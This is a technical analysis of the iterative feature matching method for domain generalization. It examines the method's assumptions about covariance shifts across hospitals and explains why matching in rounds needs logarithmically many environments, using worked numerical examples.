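The theorem assumes that each round finds the exact largest match, but Chen and colleagues state no guarantee that gradient descent does so. If gradient descent misses a match that exists, the binary search moves to a smaller dimension, and the algorithm can lose an invariant direction. In round 1 of the example, missing the two-dimensional match could leave s as the only feature. If the tolerance is too loose, the algorithm accepts spurious directions that nearly match.

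*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, an earlier paper on the subspace methods mentioned above, presents algorithms that avoid this problem by finding the invariant directions without non-convex optimization.

### Covariances or raw second moments?

The matching condition in both versions of the paper uses E[XXᵀ | Y], the average product of each pair of measurements given Y. The means aren't subtracted first, so each entry equals the covariance of two measurements plus the product of their means. However, the proof in the 2021 version and the gradient descent objective in the NeurIPS version use covariances.

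The difference matters because the means of the spurious features vary between hospitals. The product of a nonzero invariant mean and a spurious mean then varies too, and so does the corresponding entry of E[XXᵀ | Y], even though the two features are independent given the label. A spurious direction that matches on its own can therefore stop matching when combined with an invariant direction whose mean is nonzero. This breaks the argument that the largest match contains every invariant direction.

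Take hospitals 1 and 2 from the example with the same variances, but let x₂ have mean 2 in hospital 1 and mean 1 in hospital 2, and let x₃ have mean 0 in both. The average products are:

| Average product, given the label | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ with itself | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ with itself | 8 | 2 |
| x₃ with itself | 1 | 4 |
| x₁ with x₂ | 2 | 1 |

The products of x₃ with the other two features average zero in both hospitals. The difference between the two matrices has eigenvalues of about 6.16, −0.16 and −3, so the largest match now has only one dimension. Since r = 1, the algorithm stops after one round. It may return x₁, but it may equally return (x₂ + √2·x₃)/√3, whose average square is 3.33 in both hospitals. A classifier using this combination is 79.3% accurate in hospital 1 and 20.7% accurate after the flip. The failure doesn't depend on the exact numbers, since small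 changes to the covariances don't change the signs of the eigenvalues. If the algorithm matches covariances instead, the largest match has two dimensions and contains x₁, as before.

In that case, x₁ is at least one of the possible answers. With three hospitals, the largest match can exclude it altogether. Let x₁ have mean 1 and variance 1 as before, and let the spurious features have these means and variances:

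| | Means of x₂ and x₃ | Variances of x₂ and x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 2 and 0 | 1 and 5 |
| Second hospital | 0 and 2 | 5 and 1 |
| Third hospital | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |

The average squares of x₂ and x₃ are 5 in every hospital, and their product averages zero, so x₂ and x₃ together form a two-dimensional match. No match can combine x₁ with a spurious direction, because the average products of x₁ with x₂ and x₃ vary across hospitals, at (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). The algorithm would keep both spurious features and discard the only invariant one. This example needs an exact coincidence, which has probability zero under the smoothed covariance assumption, but it shows that the condition as printed can select only spurious features. If the condition used covariances instead, x₁ would be the only direction that matches.

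We should therefore read the condition as applying to covariances, computed after subtracting the mean of each class in each hospital. Also matching the means is harmless, since the invariant directions have the same means in every hospital, and Chen and colleagues include this in the matching loss in their experiments.

### How IFM differs from CORAL

Chen and colleagues describe CORAL as the existing method closest to IFM and treat their theorem as justifying feature matching in general. But their proof covers only IFM, which differs from CORAL in three ways.

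- **Orthonormal featurizer.** CORAL does not require the rows of its featurizer to be orthonormal, so it can reduce the penalty by shrinking a feature. The variances of x₂ in hospitals 1 and 2 differ by 3, which contributes 9 to a squared penalty. If the featurizer multiplies x₂ by 0.1, the contribution falls to 0.0009. The classifier can then make the weight on x₂ ten times larger, and its predictions don't change.
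- **Matching without the classification loss.** CORAL minimizes the classification loss and the mismatch together, so it can keep a spurious feature when the gain in training accuracy outweighs the penalty. IFM completes its matching before it trains a classifier. It uses the labels only to separate sick patients from healthy ones, so it also keeps invariant features that say nothing about the label.
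- **Several matching steps on disjoint environments.** CORAL matches features once, at the last layer of a network, using all the environments. IFM matches after each projection and uses different environments each time, which Chen and colleagues say is necessary for their guarantee.

The separation between matching and classification doesn't carry over easily to neural networks. In their 2021 version, Chen and colleagues write that matching without the classification loss would fail to extract informative features from image data. In their image experiments, they train the classifier and match features at the same time, as CORAL does, but they match at several layers.

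## What must be true of the way spurious features shift?

IFM removes spurious directions by finding covariances that differ between hospitals, so the number of hospitals it needs depends on how the hospitals differ. If the spurious covariances were the same everywhere, matching them would not remove any spurious directions. Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each hospital's spurious covariance contains its own random noise in every direction.

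### Two assumptions about the spurious covariance

In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the spurious covariances of different hospitals differ only in scale:

Σ₂ᵉ = σ_e²·I

Chen and colleagues replace this with the smoothed covariance assumption:

Σ₂ᵉ = M_e + G_eG_eᵀ

Here M_e is an arbitrary covariance matrix, which can differ from hospital to hospital, and G_e is a d_s × d_s matrix with independent standard normal entries. An adversary may choose the matrices M_e to make the algorithm fail, as long as the squared norm of each is at most D. (The norm of a covariance matrix is the largest variance it gives to any direction of length 1.) The adversary must choose them without seeing the matrices G_e. Otherwise, the adversary could set M_e to c·I − G_eG_eᵀ for some large c, and every hospital would have the same covariance, c·I. The spurious means can be anything, because the proof for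 IFM uses only covariances.

The idea of adding noise to an adversary's choice comes from smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed to explain why the simplex algorithm is usually fast in practice. The algorithm solves linear optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest production plan, but it takes exponentially many steps on some specially constructed ones. Spielman and Teng showed that adding a little Gaussian noise to the numbers in any problem makes the expected running time polynomial, so the slow cases depend on exact coincidences in those numbers. Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to hospitals. Even if an adversary chooses hospitals whose spurious features match, random noise breaks the match.

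The noise in the paper's model is large, though. As in the ERM example, it adds a variance of about d_s to any direction fixed in advance. With 1,000 spurious features, that is 1,000, give or take 45. The noise adds about 4,000 to the noisiest direction and almost nothing to the least noisy. Unless M_e has variances in the thousands, the noise makes up most of the covariance.

Smaller noise would also work. If the noise entries had standard deviation τ instead of 1, we could divide every spurious feature by τ and get the original assumption back, with D replaced by D/τ⁴. Noise entries a hundred times smaller would add about 18 to log D, and the number of environments in the theorem grows only with log D, though the constant that multiplies it is unspecified. This argument relies on unlimited data, which reveals even tiny differences in covariance. The size of the noise matters less than whether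 it covers every direction and is independent across hospitals.

### Shifts in every direction, in the means, and in a few directions

Let Δ be the difference between the covariances of the spurious features at two hospitals. A full-rank mixing matrix S changes the sizes of Δ's eigenvalues but not how many are positive or negative, and the invariant features add r zero eigenvalues. By the rule for the largest match, the number of spurious dimensions that survive matching across a pair of hospitals is the number of zero eigenvalues of Δ plus the smaller of its positive and negative eigenvalue counts.

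Suppose the original assumption of Rosenfeld and colleagues holds, and the spurious variance σ_e² is 2 in one hospital and 1 in another. Then Δ = I, whose eigenvalues are all positive, so no mixture of spurious features can match across the two hospitals. The largest match has exactly r dimensions, so IFM finishes after one round with two hospitals. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* uses the same fact in a method that needs only one pair of environments with different σ_e.

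In the model where IRM needs more than d_s environments, covariance matching needs two. The smoothed covariance assumption makes matching harder. When random noise dominates, about half of Δ's eigenvalues are positive and half are negative, so about half of the spurious dimensions survive the first pair of environments. IFM needs several rounds because of these mixed signs, and would finish in one if one hospital were much noisier than the other in every direction. With 1,000 spurious features, a gap of a little over 4,000 between the arbitrary parts in every direction would be enough, because the random part of the quieter hospital's covariance is too small to close it.

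If only the spurious means shift, Δ is zero and every direction passes the covariance test. For example, sick patients might get more laboratory tests than healthy ones on average, by an amount that varies between hospitals, while the spread in the number of tests is the same everywhere. IFM would then go through every group of hospitals without removing any directions.

If the method also matches the means, each hospital after the first removes at most one more spurious dimension. Removing 1,000 therefore takes 1,001 hospitals, as it does for the subspace method that uses only means. With five hospitals, at least 996 would remain. If the five mean vectors are linearly independent, one of the remaining mixtures of spurious features has the same nonzero mean in all five hospitals. A classifier trained after matching would use that mixture and lose accuracy when the means change sign.

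Hospitals might also differ in only a few directions. If every difference matrix has rank at most 2s (at most 2s nonzero eigenvalues), matching a pair of hospitals removes at most 2s spurious dimensions, so IFM needs at least d_s/(2s) rounds of pairs to remove all d_s. For 1,000 spurious features and s = 5, that is at least 100 rounds.

IFM would usually need more hospitals. Suppose all hospitals share a common spurious covariance, and each one adds extra variance along five directions of its own. Then Δ has five positive and five negative eigenvalues, which can cancel, so a pair removes only five dimensions. IFM needs about 200 rounds and 400 hospitals. A method that compares all the hospitals at once could use fewer, but any method that relies on covariances needs at least 200, because E hospitals add variance along at most 5E directions and the method can't detect the other spurious directions.

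| Shift between hospitals, with 1,000 spurious features | Eigenvalues of Δ | Dimensions removed by the first pair | Hospitals IFM needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same change of variance in every direction | 1,000 of one sign | 1,000 | 2 |
| Random noise in every direction | About 500 positive, 500 negative | About 500 | Grows with log d_s |
| Five extra directions per hospital | 5 positive, 5 negative, 990 zero | 5 | About 400 |
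| Means only, matching means as well | All zero | 1 | 1,001 |

The result that iterative feature matching (IFM) needs only logarithmically many training environments depends on shifts that affect a constant fraction of the remaining spurious directions in every round. Gaussian noise guarantees this but is a stronger condition than IFM needs, since only the signs of the eigenvalues on those directions matter.

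Leftover spurious directions do less harm if new hospitals also differ in only a few ways. A classifier that relies on hundreds of directions that never varied in training may lose only a little accuracy if a new hospital shifts five of them. The flip test of Chen and colleagues reverses the means of all the spurious features at once, which is a much larger change than any among the training hospitals in the low-rank example. A developer who expects new hospitals to resemble the old ones has less reason to remove every spurious direction.

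### Conditions on the features and the mixing

The theorem also needs several conditions on how the features relate to each other and to the measurements.

S must have full rank. Chen and colleagues state only that the columns of S for the invariant features have rank r, but their proof uses the stronger condition. Suppose there is one invariant and one spurious feature, and both measurements equal Z₁ + Z₂. The stated condition holds, but no algorithm can recover Z₁. The difference between the two measurements is zero for every patient, so its distribution is the same in every hospital. With r = 1, IFM would keep this difference, discard the sum, and train a classifier that can only guess.

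The covariance Σ₁ of the invariant features must be nonsingular, meaning that no linear combination of them has zero variance given the label. Otherwise, the formula Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ for the invariant predictor is undefined. This condition matters least in practice, because a combination with zero variance and a nonzero mean identifies the label perfectly, and IFM would still keep it.

The invariant and spurious features must be independent given the label. Suppose x₁ is invariant with mean 1 and variance 1, and x₂ is spurious with mean 2. In hospital A, x₂ has variance 2 and its covariance with x₁ is 0.5. In hospital B, x₂ has variance 1 and its covariance with x₁ is zero. The difference x₂ − x₁ has variance 2 in both hospitals, so IFM could keep it instead of x₁. A classifier using this difference is 76.0% accurate in both hospitals and 1.7% accurate after the flip. Matching can still work with some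 dependence. If the covariance between x₁ and x₂ were 0.5 in both hospitals, it would cancel when we subtract one covariance matrix from the other, and only x₁ would match.

The noise must be independent across hospitals. If two hospitals share the same G_e, the noise cancels in their difference matrix and leaves only M₁ − M₂, which the adversary can set to zero. A partly shared G_e does less harm because the remaining difference still covers every direction, but that difference is smaller and harder to detect with limited data. The noise must also be independent between rounds, because if new hospitals had the same noise as the old ones, the directions that survived the earlier round would survive again.

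Chen and colleagues also assume equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and class means that mirror each other around zero, but they write that both simplifications are easy to drop. Matching doesn't need Gaussian features either, because it compares only covariances. But if the features aren't Gaussian, the final classifier may not equal Σ₁⁻¹μ₁, which is the best linear classifier only for certain distributions.

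### Exact and approximate invariance

The mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁ of the invariant features must be exactly the same in every hospital, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. Suppose there are 3 invariant and 32 spurious features. With exact invariance, the largest match could have 19 dimensions, including all three invariant directions. If the variances of the invariant features differ by 1% between two hospitals, the difference matrix has no zero eigenvalues, so the largest match has at most 17 dimensions. It is then no longer guaranteed to contain the invariant directions, and IFM may discard the features it was designed to keep.

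In practice, IFM accepts small mismatches, so a 1% difference might pass. The tolerance has to be larger than the drift in the invariant features and smaller than the differences in the spurious ones. Such a tolerance is easy to find in the smoothed model with 32 spurious features, where the variance of a typical spurious direction differs by about 11 between hospitals. If the invariant and spurious features drift by similar amounts, no tolerance separates them. Covariance matching ignores the means, so if μ₁ drifts, IFM keeps the feature and its classifier fits the average of the training hospitals.

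Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, argue that requiring the label's whole distribution, given the features, to stay the same across environments can be too restrictive. They weaken this requirement by letting the distribution change as long as it splits into two parts, one that is the same everywhere and one that varies but can be estimated without labels.

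For example, suppose that at every hospital, a blood marker averages 10 in sick patients of a certain age and 4 in healthy ones. The proportion of patients that age who are sick varies between hospitals. A new hospital has no labels yet, but the marker averages 5.5 among its patients of that age. This average is a mixture of 10 and 4, so the proportion of sick patients is (5.5 − 4)/(10 − 4), or 25%. Only the marker's average, given age and illness, has to be invariant here, whereas feature matching requires the whole distribution to match.

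Goddard and Xiang also prove guarantees on the error in a new environment that depend on how far the data depart from invariance, the estimation error and the sample size. The theorem for IFM has no such guarantee, so it doesn't cover data that are almost invariant. But Goddard and Xiang's method needs unlabelled data from the new hospital, which domain generalization doesn't allow. It also needs a marker like the one in the example, and the wrong choice of other features to condition on can break it. The method outperformed those they compared it with on simulated data and on a laboratory optical system in which experimenters control the shifts, but neither test shows how common such markers are in hospitals.

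### Nonlinear mixing

IFM looks for linear combinations of the measurements, so it can fail when the measurements mix the features nonlinearly. Suppose the learner observes X₁ = Z₁ + Z₂² and X₂ = Z₂. Then X₁ − X₂² recovers the invariant feature Z₁ exactly, but no linear combination of X₁ and X₂ isolates it. The variance of X₁ would change with the distribution of Z₂, so IFM could not keep Z₁.

A neural network could learn X₁ − X₂², but a more flexible featurizer can also use spurious features without this showing in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this for IRM by constructing a featurizer that outputs only the invariant features when a patient's spurious features lie within a certain distance of one of the training means, and all the features otherwise. With 1,000 spurious features of variance 1, we can set the distance to about 39, and at most one training patient in about 37 trillion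 falls outside it, so the featurizer looks invariant in training. At a hospital whose spurious means are far from all the training means, nearly every patient falls outside, and the classifier behaves like ERM.

Their theorem covers IRM and its variants, but this featurizer would also nearly pass a feature matching test, since its outputs have the same distribution in every hospital except for that tiny fraction of patients. An exact test on unlimited data might detect the mismatch, but a test with any realistic tolerance would not. The flip test wouldn't detect it either, because the regions surround the means of both sick and healthy patients, and changing the sign only swaps them. The featurizer would fail if the means reversed and also became much larger.

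In the linear case, each new environment further constrains the learner. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that this does not hold for nonlinear features, where the training environments must roughly cover the range of possible environments. Chen and colleagues leave the nonlinear case to future work.

### Do real shifts look random and full-dimensional?

The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues mention have too few environments to settle this. PACS contains 9,991 images in four styles. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) trains on the cartoons, photos and sketches and tests on the art paintings. With three training styles, IFM could form only one group, or compare two styles with one left over. Each image has 150,528 numbers, so if each style differed in only a few directions, three styles would reveal very little of the spurious space. The benchmark's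 creators also picked the styles to be different from one another rather than drawing them at random.

Both kinds of shift are plausible in hospitals. If one hospital's scanner makes every image slightly brighter, all the pixels shift together along one direction. If the extra brightness is the same for every patient, only the means change, and covariance matching would miss the shift. But hospitals also differ in their patients, equipment, staff habits and record-keeping, and many small differences could add up to something close to random noise.

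The second possibility has some support from biology. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, model shifts that come from many small random changes and affect every part of the data. They used gene activity data for 44 human tissues from 450 donors, treating each tissue as an environment. For 1,000 random pairs of genes, they computed how the activity of the two genes varies together in each tissue. This is close to the quantity IFM compares, although the data have no labels. The differences between these values and those for one brain tissue followed a bell curve, as their model predicts.

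The tissues weren't independent, however. The values in one tissue explained 71% of the variation in a related tissue, but only 2% in an unrelated one. When Jeong and Rothenhäusler approximated the brain cortex as a weighted average of four other tissues, the frontal cortex got a weight of 0.78 and the two fat tissues together got about 0.05. The IFM theorem allows hospitals to resemble each other, since their arbitrary parts M_e can be identical. But it also requires each hospital to have independent noise in every direction, which closely related environments may not have.

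Random, dense shifts cause a more basic problem for IFM. If a shift affects every part of the data, it affects the supposedly invariant features too, and Jeong and Rothenhäusler point out that there might be no invariant representation at all. IFM needs shifts that are dense among the spurious features and absent among the invariant ones. Their evidence supports dense shifts among the spurious features but casts doubt on the absence of shifts among the invariant ones. Their own method weights the training environments by how closely they resemble the new one, rather than looking for invariant features. This again requires unlabelled data from the new environment.

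Real environments can also change in several ways at once. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the example of a collection of wildlife photographs in which some animals appear more often than others and the test images come from new camera locations. In a collection of satellite images, both time and region vary. Conditioning on the label handles a change in how common each animal is, but it doesn't make the animals look the same at every location.

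Some accounts of invariance don't treat environments as random. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), each environment is an allowed transformation of the same learning problem, and the learner sees only some of the transformations in training. If the training hospitals all use the same brand of scanner, adding more such hospitals won't show how the images change with another brand. The smoothed covariance assumption rules this out by requiring every hospital to vary in every spurious direction.

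IFM depends most directly on the eigenvalues of the difference matrices between real environments, which none of these studies measures. Researchers could estimate them for any dataset with labels and known sources. Many eigenvalues near zero would indicate shifts in only a few directions, although truly invariant features would also produce zeros. Sampling error alone makes a difference matrix look random and full-dimensional. If we split one hospital's patients into two random halves, the difference between their estimated covariances has both positive and negative eigenvalues, even though the true difference is zero. Such a split provides a baseline, and only eigenvalues clearly larger in magnitude are evidence of a real shift.

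## Why does matching in rounds need so few environments?

Under the smoothed covariance assumption, matching on two new hospitals removes at least half of the spurious directions that IFM still keeps, and none of the invariant ones. Six pairs of hospitals are therefore enough to remove 32 spurious directions, and ten pairs can remove a thousand. Matching once over all the hospitals has no such guarantee until there are more hospitals than spurious directions. IFM's tests are no stricter, so its advantage comes from the order in which it makes its choices.

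### Why IFM keeps every invariant direction

Halving the spurious directions helps only if IFM never discards an invariant one. A match that lacks an invariant direction can't be the largest, because adding that direction gives a larger match. Chen and colleagues state this formally in Lemma A.1 of their 2021 version. If an invariant direction is perpendicular to every row of a featurizer U, they add it to U as a new row and the covariances still match.

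As stated, the lemma covers only featurizers that miss a direction completely. In the earlier example, x₁ was invariant and s was a spurious mixture with variance 2.5 in hospitals 1 and 2. The single row (x₁ + s)/√2 has variance 1.75 in both hospitals, so it matches. The lemma doesn't apply because this row isn't perpendicular to x₁, yet a classifier that uses the row relies on s. The main proof must rule out this case too, and the same idea works, since adding x₁ to the featurizer gives a two-dimensional match that contains both x₁ and s separately.

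The argument also works in later rounds. After each round, the remaining features are the r invariant directions and k surviving spurious directions, so r_t = r + k. When k reaches zero, only the invariant directions are left.

### Each new pair removes at least half

Chen and colleagues prove the logarithmic bound with concentration inequalities, which limit how far random quantities stray from their averages. A different, shorter argument uses only linear algebra and gives explicit numbers.

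Suppose k spurious directions remain, and let Δ be the k × k difference between their covariance matrices in two hospitals. A featurizer U with orthonormal rows matches the two hospitals exactly when

UΔUᵀ = 0

The diagonal entries of UΔUᵀ are the differences in variance between the hospitals, and the other entries are the differences in covariance.

Suppose Δ has p positive eigenvalues, q negative eigenvalues and no zero eigenvalues, so that p + q = k. By the rule used earlier, the number of dimensions in the largest match is the smaller of p and q, which is at most half of k. A larger match is impossible because the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues span a p-dimensional space in which every direction has more variance in the first hospital. Every direction in a match has equal variance in both hospitals, so the two spaces share only the zero vector. Their dimensions therefore add up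 to at most k, which limits the match to k − p = q dimensions. The same reasoning with the negative eigenvalues limits it to p dimensions.

For example, if there are five spurious directions, with three positive eigenvalues and two negative ones, a three-dimensional match would have to share a direction with the three-dimensional positive space, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. The variance along that direction would have to be both equal and unequal in the two hospitals, which is impossible.

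This is a standard fact about symmetric matrices. *Austere Matrices, Austere Submanifolds and Dupin Hypersurfaces* (2023), a work on geometry, uses the positive subspace in the same way. Sundararajan, Pipiras and Pourahmadi prove the full rule for time series in *Stationary subspace analysis of nonstationary covariance processes* (2019). Stationary subspace analysis looks for combinations of several time series, such as recordings of brain activity, whose statistics stay the same over time. Points in time correspond to the hospitals, and there are no labels.

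Their proof also shows how to build the match. Take a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ₊ > 0 and another with eigenvalue λ₋ < 0, and add them with weights √α and √(1 − α), where

α·λ₊ = (1 − α)·|λ₋|

If the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, α is 1/4. Repeating this for separate pairs of eigenvectors gives the whole match. In simulations, Sundararajan and colleagues found that their algebraic methods outperformed earlier ones based on numerical optimization. With two hospitals per round, IFM could use such a method instead of gradient descent.

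The argument still has to rule out zero eigenvalues, since each one would let an extra spurious direction survive. Under the smoothed covariance assumption, they have probability zero. The determinant of Δ is a polynomial in the entries of the two noise matrices, and it is zero whenever Δ has a zero eigenvalue. A polynomial in Gaussian variables equals zero with probability zero, unless it is zero for every input. This polynomial is not zero for every input, because if the first hospital's noise matrix were a large enough multiple of the identity and the second's were zero, Δ would have only positive eigenvalues, whatever matrices the adversary had chosen.

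The same reasoning applies to later rounds, provided that IFM fixes its surviving directions before using data from the new pair of hospitals. If the rows of V are the surviving directions, the new difference matrix is VΔVᵀ, where Δ is now the difference matrix for all the spurious features in the new pair. The choice of noise above makes VΔVᵀ positive too, so its determinant is nonzero with probability one.

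Each new pair therefore reduces k surviving directions to at most k/2, rounded down. With 32 spurious features, the worst case is

32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1 → 0

This takes six rounds and 12 hospitals. With 1,024 spurious features, it takes 11 rounds and 22 hospitals. For d_s spurious features, IFM needs at most ⌊log₂(d_s)⌋ + 1 rounds, with two environments in each.

IFM can finish sooner if the signs are unbalanced. If Δ has 20 positive and 12 negative eigenvalues, only 12 of the 32 directions remain after the first pair. A single pair removes the last two directions if their eigenvalues have the same sign, which happens with a probability of about 1 − 1/√2, or 29%, when the random noise dominates and d_s is large.

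Chen and colleagues handle the last two directions with one group of three hospitals. When the difference matrix of the first two hospitals has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, exactly two directions have equal variance in both hospitals. The probability that the third hospital has the same variance as the first two in either direction is zero. This reduces the total by one hospital, so 32 spurious features require 11 hospitals and 1,024 require 21.

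The halving argument depends only on the signs of the eigenvalues, so the bound D on the adversary's matrices doesn't enter into it.

### Finding r along the way

Both versions of IFM take the number of invariant dimensions, r, as an input, but in the idealized model IFM could work it out. Every new pair removes at least one spurious direction as long as any remain, so the dimension r_t keeps falling until it reaches r. When a pair removes nothing, IFM has finished. With 32 spurious features, this takes at most seven rounds and 14 hospitals, including the last pair, which only confirms the result.

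With estimated covariances, no eigenvalue is exactly zero, so this stopping rule needs a statistical test. Sundararajan and colleagues developed tests for the dimension of the stationary subspace, which corresponds to the size of a match. Their theory assumes a fixed number of series, long recordings, and a single subspace that works at every moment. They leave testing the last assumption as an open problem. IFM would face the same difficulty, since each pair of hospitals could have a match of the same size in a different subspace.

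### One match over all the hospitals

We could instead look for the largest match over all the hospitals at once. This imposes more conditions than any single round of IFM, but it can still keep a spurious direction that a few rounds would remove.

Suppose there is one invariant feature, x₁, with mean 1 and variance 1, and three independent spurious features with these variances:

| Feature | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
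|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| x₃ | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| x₄ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| x₂ + x₃ + x₄ | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The sum of the spurious features has variance 9 in all three hospitals, so a joint match can keep it alongside x₁. If each spurious feature has mean 2 among sick patients, a classifier trained on x₁ and this sum is 98.7% accurate in every training hospital but 9.0% accurate after their means reverse sign. Matching the means as well doesn't help, because they are the same in all three hospitals.

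A mixture a·x₂ + b·x₃ + c·x₄ has equal variance in hospitals 1 and 2 if a² + b² = 2c², and in hospitals 1 and 3 if a² + 2b² = 3c². Both equations hold only if a² = b² = c², so the only mixtures that match across all three hospitals, up to scaling, are x₂ + x₃ + x₄ and the three versions with one sign flipped. A fourth hospital where the features have variances 2, 3 and 5 would eliminate all four, because each would have variance 10 there, which differs from its variance in the first three hospitals.

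A direction in d_s dimensions has d_s − 1 adjustable numbers, since its length doesn't matter. Comparing E hospitals gives E − 1 equations, so we can expect some spurious direction to match until E reaches d_s + 1. With two spurious features, that threshold is three hospitals, as in the example in the first section. Király, von Bünau and colleagues (2011) illustrate the same case in *Algebraic Geometric Comparison of Probability Distributions*.

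Larger matches have more adjustable numbers but also more equations. A k-dimensional subspace of the spurious features has k(d_s − k) adjustable numbers. Each additional hospital imposes k(k + 1)/2 equations, one for each distinct entry of a k × k covariance matrix. A joint match can therefore keep k spurious directions only if

k(d_s − k) ≥ (E − 1)·k(k + 1)/2

Király and Larsen (2013), in *Fano schemes of generic intersections and machine learning*, use a theorem from algebraic geometry that makes this count exact for three or more hospitals. It holds for all sets of covariance matrices except some special ones, which have probability zero under the smoothed covariance assumption. Applied to 32 spurious features, it gives the following limits, next to those from the halving argument:

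| Hospitals | Spurious directions left by one joint match, at most | Spurious directions left by rounds of pairs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 32 | 1 | 0 |
| 33 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem counts complex solutions, while a featurizer needs real ones. If no complex solution exists, no real one does either, so the limits in the table hold. With 32 spurious features, 33 hospitals guarantee that a joint match succeeds, but fewer may be enough. For instance, two are enough when one has more variance than the other in every spurious direction. The count doesn't show how many a joint match typically needs.

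Chen and colleagues give a different estimate for joint matching. They count r × r equations from each hospital and r × d unknown entries in the featurizer, and conclude that a unique solution requires E > d/r hospitals. With 3 invariant and 32 spurious features, this gives 12 hospitals instead of 33. They call this count rough, and it differs from the exact count for two reasons.

First, it treats all r² entries of a covariance matrix as separate equations, although the matrix is symmetric. Second, it counts every entry of U as free, although rotating the rows of U doesn't change which features it keeps. Correcting for both and using one hospital as the reference changes the requirement to E > 1 + 2d_s/(r + 1), or at least 18 hospitals. Király and Larsen show that this is the exact condition in stationary subspace analysis when the covariances between the stationary and nonstationary parts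 can also change.

Second, those covariances are always zero in the IFM model, so a featurizer with both invariant and spurious rows can match across hospitals more easily. In a featurizer with two invariant rows and one spurious row, the invariant rows match automatically, and so do their covariances with the spurious row. Each additional hospital imposes only one equation, on the variance of the spurious row, so it can take 33 hospitals to rule out every such featurizer.

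Matching the means reduces the number of hospitals needed but doesn't change the pattern. If the spurious means are in general position, meaning they differ between hospitals without special coincidences, each hospital after the first removes one spurious dimension through its mean. A joint match then needs at most 17 hospitals for 32 spurious features. Rounds of pairs need at most 10, because in the worst case the number of spurious dimensions falls 32 → 15 → 7 → 3 → 1 → 0 over five rounds.

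### Committing before seeing the next hospital

IFM can do better than a joint match on the same data. Suppose it compares only hospitals 1 and 2 in the example above. The difference matrix for the spurious features has eigenvalues 1, 1 and −2, so one spurious direction survives, which can be any of a continuous range of mixtures with a² + b² = 2c². Suppose IFM picks √2·x₂ + x₄, which has variance 9 in both hospitals. Its variance in hospital 3 is 10, so comparing hospital 3 with either of the others removes it and leaves only x₁.

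A joint match on these same three hospitals keeps x₂ + x₃ + x₄. That sum also passes IFM's tests in rounds 1 and 2, but IFM discards it because the algorithm chose a different direction in round 1. To end up with a spurious direction, IFM would have had to pick one of the four bad mixtures from infinitely many possibilities, without data from hospital 3.

With 32 spurious features and 12 hospitals, matching all the hospitals jointly imposes 11 equations on each direction. Matching them in pairs over six rounds imposes only six, since IFM never compares hospitals from different pairs. Far more spurious directions satisfy the six equations than the 11. But after the first round, IFM considers only directions in the subspace it kept, which has at most 16 spurious dimensions, and each later round at least halves the number of spurious dimensions. IFM therefore discards most of the directions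 that satisfy all six equations before it reaches the later rounds.

IFM can safely commit to one largest match because every largest match contains all the invariant directions. Whichever one it picks, it keeps those directions and discards at least half of the spurious ones. No spurious direction lies in every largest match, so a simpler method can also find the invariant directions from just two environments.

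If we examine a thousand possible predictors of an illness and report the one that best fits our data, the fit tells us little, because we used the same data to choose the predictor. A good fit on new patients would be much better evidence. A joint match uses all the hospitals to choose its directions, which leaves none for an independent test. IFM uses each new group of hospitals to test directions that were chosen without it.

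Chen and colleagues describe this by saying that iteration prevents environments from "colluding" to create a solution that uses spurious features. Colluding here refers to directions such as x₂ + x₃ + x₄, which depend on the covariances of all three hospitals at once. In the 2021 version, they attribute the benefit to avoiding end-to-end training, in which an algorithm adjusts all the projections together. Their formal result for later rounds, Corollary 5.3, has the same structure as the halving argument. It holds the earlier projection fixed and shows that any new projection that keeps too many of the remaining spurious directions fails to match across a new group of hospitals.

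### New hospitals must differ in new ways

A hospital that IFM has not used before isn't necessarily a useful test. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with three independent time series whose variances at time u are 2 + sin(2πu), 3 − sin(2πu) and 1 + sin(2πu). Adding the second series to either of the others cancels the sine terms, so the sum has a constant variance of 5 with the first series and 4 with the third.

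If these moments came from hospitals, every difference matrix would be a multiple of diag(1, −1, 1). Any direction that matched in the first pair would match in all the others, so IFM would not remove it, no matter how many hospitals it used. Something like this could happen if the hospitals differed only in, say, the age of their equipment, and that difference changed all the variances in fixed proportions.

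Stationary subspace analysis looks for combinations that stay constant, so either sum is a valid answer. But in domain generalization, both sums would be spurious if their means could reverse at a new hospital.

The smoothed covariance assumption rules out such a fixed pattern, because each hospital has its own independent noise.

### What happens if IFM reuses hospitals

A second round on the same pair of hospitals removes nothing, as the earlier worked example showed. IFM could instead compare one old hospital with one new one, as in the example with hospital 3, and the halving argument would still work. With everything about the old hospital fixed, the determinant of the new difference matrix is a polynomial in the new hospital's noise. This polynomial isn't zero everywhere, because a large multiple of the identity as the noise matrix makes every eigenvalue of the difference matrix negative.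 The determinant is therefore nonzero with probability one, and at least half of the surviving directions disappear.

This variant needs only one new hospital per round after the first. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues doesn't work this way, because it uses disjoint groups. The table shows how many hospitals are enough for each method under the smoothed covariance assumption, when it matches covariances alone:

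| Spurious features | One joint match | Rounds of two new hospitals | Rounds of one old and one new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 33 | 12 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 1,025 | 22 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 40 | 21 |

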